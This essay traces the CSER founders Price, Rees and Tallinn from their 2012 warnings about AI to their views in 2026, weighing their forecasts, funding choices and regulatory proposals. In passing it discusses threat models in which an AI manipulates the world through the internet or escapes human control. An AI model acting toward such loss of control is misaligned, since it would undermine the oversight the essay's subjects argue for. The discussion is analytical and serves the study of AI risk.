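Kathleen Richardson, the anthropologist of robots, gave the most sceptical answers in the University of Cambridge Department of Engineering's 2013 discussion. She said that no robot had ever risen up against people, and that the fear of robots probably had more to do with people's fear of one another. She also warned that imagining machines as more powerful than they are helps to make them so. Her explanation is a better reply to the headlines than to Price, who was not predicting a revolt. Like Sandberg's theory, it is limited because the reasons people fear something, or laugh at it, do not show whether it is dangerous.

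Wolpert, the Cambridge engineer, pointed to computer viruses, which copy themselves and do damage but get their intelligence from a malicious designer. He expected the benefits of robots to outweigh their misuse, just as computers had been worth having despite viruses. That is a reasonable forecast for the near future, but it doesn't cover machines that design better machines.

In August 2013, AI researchers debated the subject at a large international AI conference in Beijing, where Stuart Russell of Berkeley chaired a panel on what would happen if the field succeeded. In *IJCAI 2013 Panel*, Bryson (2013), one of the speakers, reports that the panellists disagreed about whether humanity ever faces existential threats. She pointed out that whole cultures and species had been wiped out. When one of the optimists replied that this had only ever happened to some people, not everyone, she answered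 that "groups are getting bigger."

Sebastian Thrun, who had developed Google's driverless car, was "extremely optimistic" and seemed to want people not to be afraid. Russell wanted AI researchers to organise themselves as scientists had over biological weapons, and to do better than the physicists. Bryson, more practically, recommended not building machines that care about their social status, so that they would neither suffer from being subordinate nor want to be in charge. She had expected people to skip a Friday afternoon session to see Beijing, but the hall was full. The turnout shows that AI researchers were interested in the question, though not that they were worried.

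### Less Wrong's mixed feelings

The people who had worried about AI longest were both pleased and exasperated. The user who started the Less Wrong thread guessed that the number of people who had heard the term "existential risk" had doubled a few times that day. Another user recalled an argument that famous academics avoid risky topics until those topics become fashionable, then take them over from the people who first worked on them. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that if this reduced existential risk, he would be the first to raise a glass to its "fashionability".

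Their main complaint was about an article in the Sunday Times. One user copied out a passage in which the journalist portrayed Yudkowsky as implying that a rule against killing babies could easily be programmed into a machine. Yudkowsky was known for arguing nearly the opposite, that human values are extremely hard to program. The user wrote to the journalist, who denied making a mistake.

The essay that Price, one of the centre's founders, published two months later was received much better. In the Less Wrong thread *NYT Article about Existential Risk from AI*, one reader praised him for explaining that a machine could be dangerous without being malicious, and for leaving out the Terminator. The essay did not persuade many of the commenters on the New York Times site, and several Less Wrong readers were dismayed by those comments, which they thought missed the point.

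### Whether the publicity helped

According to WNYC Studios, Rees told *On the Media* that he had been "amazed at the generally positive response" to a big article in a British newspaper, and that robots from science fiction films had given journalists "all the ingredients of a good story". He agreed with the presenter that coverage depends more on the scale of the mayhem than on its likelihood. He saw this as a reason to have the centre, because the risks that appeal most to journalists may be the least probable, and "flaky scare mongers" could take over the subject without academics to sort the likely risks from the unlikely ones. His impression of the response is weak evidence, since people who dismissed the idea as silly had little reason to write to him.

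The project survived the publicity. CSER was still looking for seed money in November 2012, and Price records that it won a large research project from the Templeton World Charity Foundation three years later. Ó hÉigeartaigh, by then CSER's executive director, told the foundation that the grant had been "absolutely central" to its recent success because traditional funders did not easily support such far-reaching work. He said the grant had paid for five postdoctoral researchers. He was speaking to the funder, so some warmth is to be expected. Nobody seems to have measured opinion before and after the launch, and the headlines may have attracted some supporters and put off others.

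CSER's later conduct suggests that it saw a drawback to press attention. In January 2015 it helped to organise a conference for leading AI researchers, and the organisers kept journalists away so that people could speak openly. Thousands of researchers later signed an open letter that came out of the conference, which called for more work on making AI beneficial and avoiding its dangers.

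## What the founders said later, and how the 2012 claims stand in 2026

On 26 February 2014 the three founders gave a free public lecture in Cambridge with the subtitle *Surviving the 21st Century*. In the notice for the lecture, *Existential Risk*, Price, Rees and Tallinn (2014) wrote that human technology might become the biggest danger to the survival of the species "in the coming century". Price's longer time frame in 2012, "this century or next", was for the arrival of machine intelligence, whereas the lecture covered every dangerous technology, including engineered viruses. The notice also ranked the danger without giving its probability, so the greatest threat to survival might still be a small one.

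According to CSER's *About us*, its first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, and the centre grew to a full-time team of fourteen working on biological and environmental risks as well as AI. In 2016 it launched the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a ten-year, £10 million project on AI, with Price as academic director until 2021. Both centres joined Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which opened in 2023. Meanwhile, the founders came to disagree more about AI.

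### Rees puts biology first

In the 2013 discussion published by the University of Cambridge Department of Engineering, Rees worried that the computer networks people depend on could behave like a single "brain" with goals contrary to human welfare. In a February 2017 lecture at the University of Bath, published in part in *The World in 2050 and Beyond*, he began with more ordinary network failures. He pointed out that power grids, air traffic control and international finance could break down without any mind of their own, and that supermarket shelves would be empty within days if supply chains failed.

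Rees expected accidents and terrorism involving engineered organisms to be a concern within ten or fifteen years, by 2027 to 2032. Building an atomic bomb takes large, specialised facilities, but biologists use small equipment that also has innocent purposes. He doubted that any government could enforce rules on its use worldwide, any more than governments could enforce the drug laws. He warned that "the global village will have its village idiots" and that they would have global range.

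He discussed AI only in the part of the lecture about 2050 and beyond. He suggested that a machine that got into the internet might manipulate the rest of the world in pursuit of goals that had nothing to do with human wishes, but he didn't say how likely he thought this was. He reported that some experts took it seriously, while others worried less about artificial intelligence than about "real stupidity". He said human-level AI might take decades or centuries.

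Some of his examples of slow progress were manual tasks. Robots moved pieces on a real chessboard more clumsily than a child and could not tie shoelaces. He expected plumbing and gardening to be among the hardest jobs to automate, and thought machines would take over routine legal work and medical diagnosis. Separating manual from mental work in this way was sensible, and it is a reason not to judge the arrival of machine intelligence by robots' manual skill.

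Rees was also fairly relaxed about machines eventually surpassing people. He predicted that AI would "utterly" swamp the thinking of human-type brains in the far future, and he wished space pioneers good luck in modifying themselves, perhaps into a new species. Advanced life might then survive a catastrophe on Earth. Someone who cares mainly about whether advanced life survives has less to fear from capable machines than someone who cares about whether humans survive.

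### Price and the low bar

Price focused less on forecasts than on when people can safely ignore them. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", described warnings about existential risk as "fearmongering narratives". Price and Matthew Connolly replied in a letter to the journal that October. In the same month Price set out his own argument in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, and he offered its title as a slogan to put beside "correlation is not causation".

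The rule lowers the threshold for taking a danger seriously as the possible damage grows. Price borrowed a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Hospital emergency departments accept many false alarms to avoid sending home someone having a heart attack, but criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake. If AI might cause extinction, the worse mistake is missing a real danger, so Price put the burden of proof on people who want to drop the subject.

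His main example was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. The day before, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the booster rockets, had argued for hours that a launch in freezing weather was too dangerous. NASA officials were scornful, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. NASA's management later told the official inquiry that they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The NASA engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted put the real risk at about 1 in 100. These figures differed a thousandfold for a machine that NASA had already flown many times, which is a good reason to distrust very small risk estimates for a technology with no such record.

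Price wanted a much stricter safety standard for AI and took it from commercial aviation. He assumed about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident in 10 million flights. He called this a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species.

Nobody can apply the figure without knowing whether it covers a year, an AI model or some other unit, because an airline's risk recurs with every flight. A 1 in 10 million risk of extinction each year would add up to about 1 in 100,000 over a century. If the limit applied to each new AI model instead, the total risk would depend on how many models companies trained.

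It is also far too lenient if the acceptable probability must fall in proportion to the damage. Suppose a serious accident kills 150 people. At one accident in 10 million flights, the expected number of deaths per flight is 0.000015. For a risk to eight billion lives to match that number, the chance of disaster would have to be about 1 in 500 trillion. No argument about a new technology can be that secure, so anyone who applied this rule could hardly ever dismiss an imaginable catastrophe, including Sandberg's summoned demons.

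Price advised people to listen to experts, as far as they can tell who the experts are, and not to doubt them merely because the news is unwelcome. Stuart Russell and other leading computer scientists have warned about AI, while nobody of similar standing in a relevant science warns about demons. This is a reasonable way to tell the two apart, but it relies on expertise, since the imagined damage could be equally large in both cases.

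The rule is less help in choosing between AI and engineered viruses, because both involve serious experts and enormous possible losses. A funder with one grant to give would also need to know how likely each danger is and how much the money would reduce it. Price accepted that time and money are limited, and argued for studying the immediate and long-term risks of AI together. Regulators have to deal with both, and decisions made now may limit what people can do later. That is a good reply to *Nature*'s choice between today's risks and tomorrow's, but it doesn't settle how to divide the money.

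Price was right that *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to be nearly certain that the risk was negligible. He stressed that he was not taking a position on how large it was. He was less fair to another of their arguments, that talk of all-powerful machines helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Price took this as an attack on scientists' motives, but it could be true even if every scientist were sincere. Tallinn, for example, invested in AI even though he sincerely feared it.

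### Tallinn's Plan A

Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind, a British AI company that Google bought in 2014, and sat on its board. In May 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round. Anthropic (2021) said it had raised $124 million to develop large AI systems that people could steer and interpret. The company's chief executive was Dario Amodei, who had told Tallinn ten years earlier that there might be no danger to avert.

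Tallinn explained his reasoning in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, an interview from April 2023. "I want to displace money that doesn't care", he said. He had welcomed Anthropic's focus on safety but thought that another competitor was "proliferation" and might speed everything up. Instead of joining its board, he argued for a seat for Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the institute where Yudkowsky worked.

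Tallinn's investment in Anthropic sat awkwardly with what he had told an interviewer in July 2019, in Palladium's *‘We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power’*. He joked that the "remaining lifetime of humanity" might be better measured in clock cycles, the ticks of a computer's processor, so that every new processor shortened it. Anthropic said it would spend its money on research that needed a lot of computing, which by Tallinn's own reckoning would use up some of that time.

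His defence is that Anthropic's founders could easily have raised the money elsewhere, and that his profits pay for safety work. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, Tallinn (2025) reported $51 million in grants for 2024, more than 250 times what Popular Science said he would provide to start CSER. He also pledged at least $10 million to the 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on global catastrophic risks. About 86% of that round's funding, across 89 recommended organisations, was for AI and 7% was for biological risks, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

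It is very hard to tell whether those grants did more good than the investments did harm. The policy also works badly if AGI comes soon, because shares in a private company are difficult to sell and the money may arrive too late.

In 2019 Tallinn described it as "good news" that the leading developers had recognised the problem. By 2023 he thought that "Plan A failed". He complained that AI companies were worried in private but avoided doing anything about it in public. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he had co-founded, had just called in an open letter for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. Anthropic didn't sign, and one of its founders explained that it never signed petitions. Tallinn still considered Anthropic much more careful than the other laboratories he had seen, but he was no longer sure that anyone should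 be doing such work.

### From preparing to stopping

Tallinn's demands on governments also grew. In 2019 he wanted them only to prepare to regulate computing power, much as they regulate nuclear materials, in case things got out of hand. He argued that algorithms are easy to hide, but satellites can observe large collections of processors and the energy they draw. In 2023 he called for a cap on the computing power that companies may use to train a new model. By December 2026 he wanted training to stop altogether but would let people keep using existing models, according to a BBC interview reported in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026).

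His dates also moved. In 2019 his median forecast for AGI was "in the 2040s somewhere", assuming that no other disaster stopped progress first, and he put the chance within ten years at more than 1%. His gloomy remark in the Copenhagen taxi had implied a risk of about one in five that AI would kill him. If AGI had an even chance of arriving by the mid-2040s, that would mean it had roughly a 40% chance of killing him if it came. In 2026 he told the BBC that he expected "extinction in the next few years" if people did not keep AI under control, but he did not say how likely they were to fail.

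He had also said in 2019 that it was "pretty much hopeless" to try to get governments up to speed if AGI was only ten years away. In 2026 he asked governments to act within a few years and complained that none of them had realised what was about to happen. He saw one step in the right direction, after the Trump administration stopped the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models.

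The BBC noted that critics think the biggest developers want rules to protect their lead, and that frightening predictions are advertising. A halt that left current models in use might suit the companies with the best ones. But calling for one would be a strange way to promote Anthropic's shares, since the company's growth depends partly on making better models.

The milder idea, a cap on computing power, has a more practical difficulty. In the same week Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the company's 2026 models had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, so a cap at that level would not have stopped them. Kaplan was answering a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for limits based partly on how well a model predicts text. He objected that this measure misses what a model gains afterwards from reinforcement learning,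 in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Limiting text prediction alone, he argued, would push companies towards more of this possibly riskier training. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the matter. But a cap on computing power has a similar weakness, because researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same number of operations, so regulators would have to keep lowering the cap.

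### From computing power to ability

Tallinn told the BBC that AI was improving exponentially because it was helping to build more AI. In 2012, he and Price had expected something like this to happen once computers could program better than people. Their evidence then was a curve of computing power, which does not measure ability.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, now publishes a curve of their ability. It measures each model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's tests, which are mostly software tasks, the best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and METR has found that the horizon doubles in a matter of months.

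This supports the founders' prediction about programming. But someone still has to catch the failures of a model that succeeds half the time, and it is easier to train models on tasks with checkable answers than on work that is hard to judge.

The founders next claimed that technology would then advance at "the speed of silicon". The evidence for this is weaker, because AI can help to build AI without setting the pace. In a 2019 interview with Palladium, Tallinn mentioned "learning to learn", a Google Brain project in which AI created other AIs, and described it as a division of labour between the researchers and their programs. He also recalled a sceptic at DeepMind who had felt AGI was at least 300 years away because he typically waited a week for experimental results. The sceptic later changed his mind, but a machine that designs experiments also has to wait for the results.

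Programming an experiment and thinking of a good one are also different skills, which Price and Tallinn had not separated in 2012.

By 2019 Tallinn was describing a more gradual process, based on an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler, in which people and their AI tools form one system that improves AI and the machines do a growing share of the work. This fits AI development in 2026 better than Good's picture of a machine that designs its own successor. It also means there may be no clear moment when an intelligence explosion begins, and so no obvious point at which to stop.

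### Trained, not assembled

Today's models are neural networks that companies first train to predict text and then improve by reinforcement learning. Nobody had to scan a brain, so the roadmap that Price and Tallinn cited for the middle of the century described a different route. Good's 1965 guess about neural networks and reinforcement was closer.

This weakens what Price and Tallinn had thought was perhaps the best reason for optimism, that developers were still putting AI together "piece by piece". Engineers who train a network do not choose its pieces, and they have to find out afterwards what it can do. Rees said in 2017 that the designers of programs that played Go and poker did not know how the programs reached their decisions. In 2019 Tallinn said that people might "pull an evolution", producing intelligence with huge amounts of computing and never really understanding what had happened.

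Training on text also gives some reason for hope. The pessimists of 2012 expected human values to be foreign to a machine because it lacked our evolutionary history. A network trained on vast amounts of human writing has learned a great deal about what people value. That knowledge does not give it those values, but developers no longer have to explain them to a machine from scratch.

Tallinn's side of his 2011 argument with Karnofsky has also held up well. Karnofsky had thought that the first AGI would only give advice, like Google Maps, but companies now let their models write and run code. Whether those models already count as AGI depends on how many kinds of intellectual work one includes, but developers let them act without settling that question first.

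No machine has done to people what people have done to gorillas. AI has not taken control of the resources humanity depends on, and a government could still stop a company from releasing a model. A system that gets out of hand until its engineers notice and stop it is concerning, but much less serious than the permanent loss of control the founders feared.

The absence of a catastrophe since 2012 is even weaker evidence about the AI warnings than about Rees's odds on civilisation's survival, because for most of that time no machine could have caused one.
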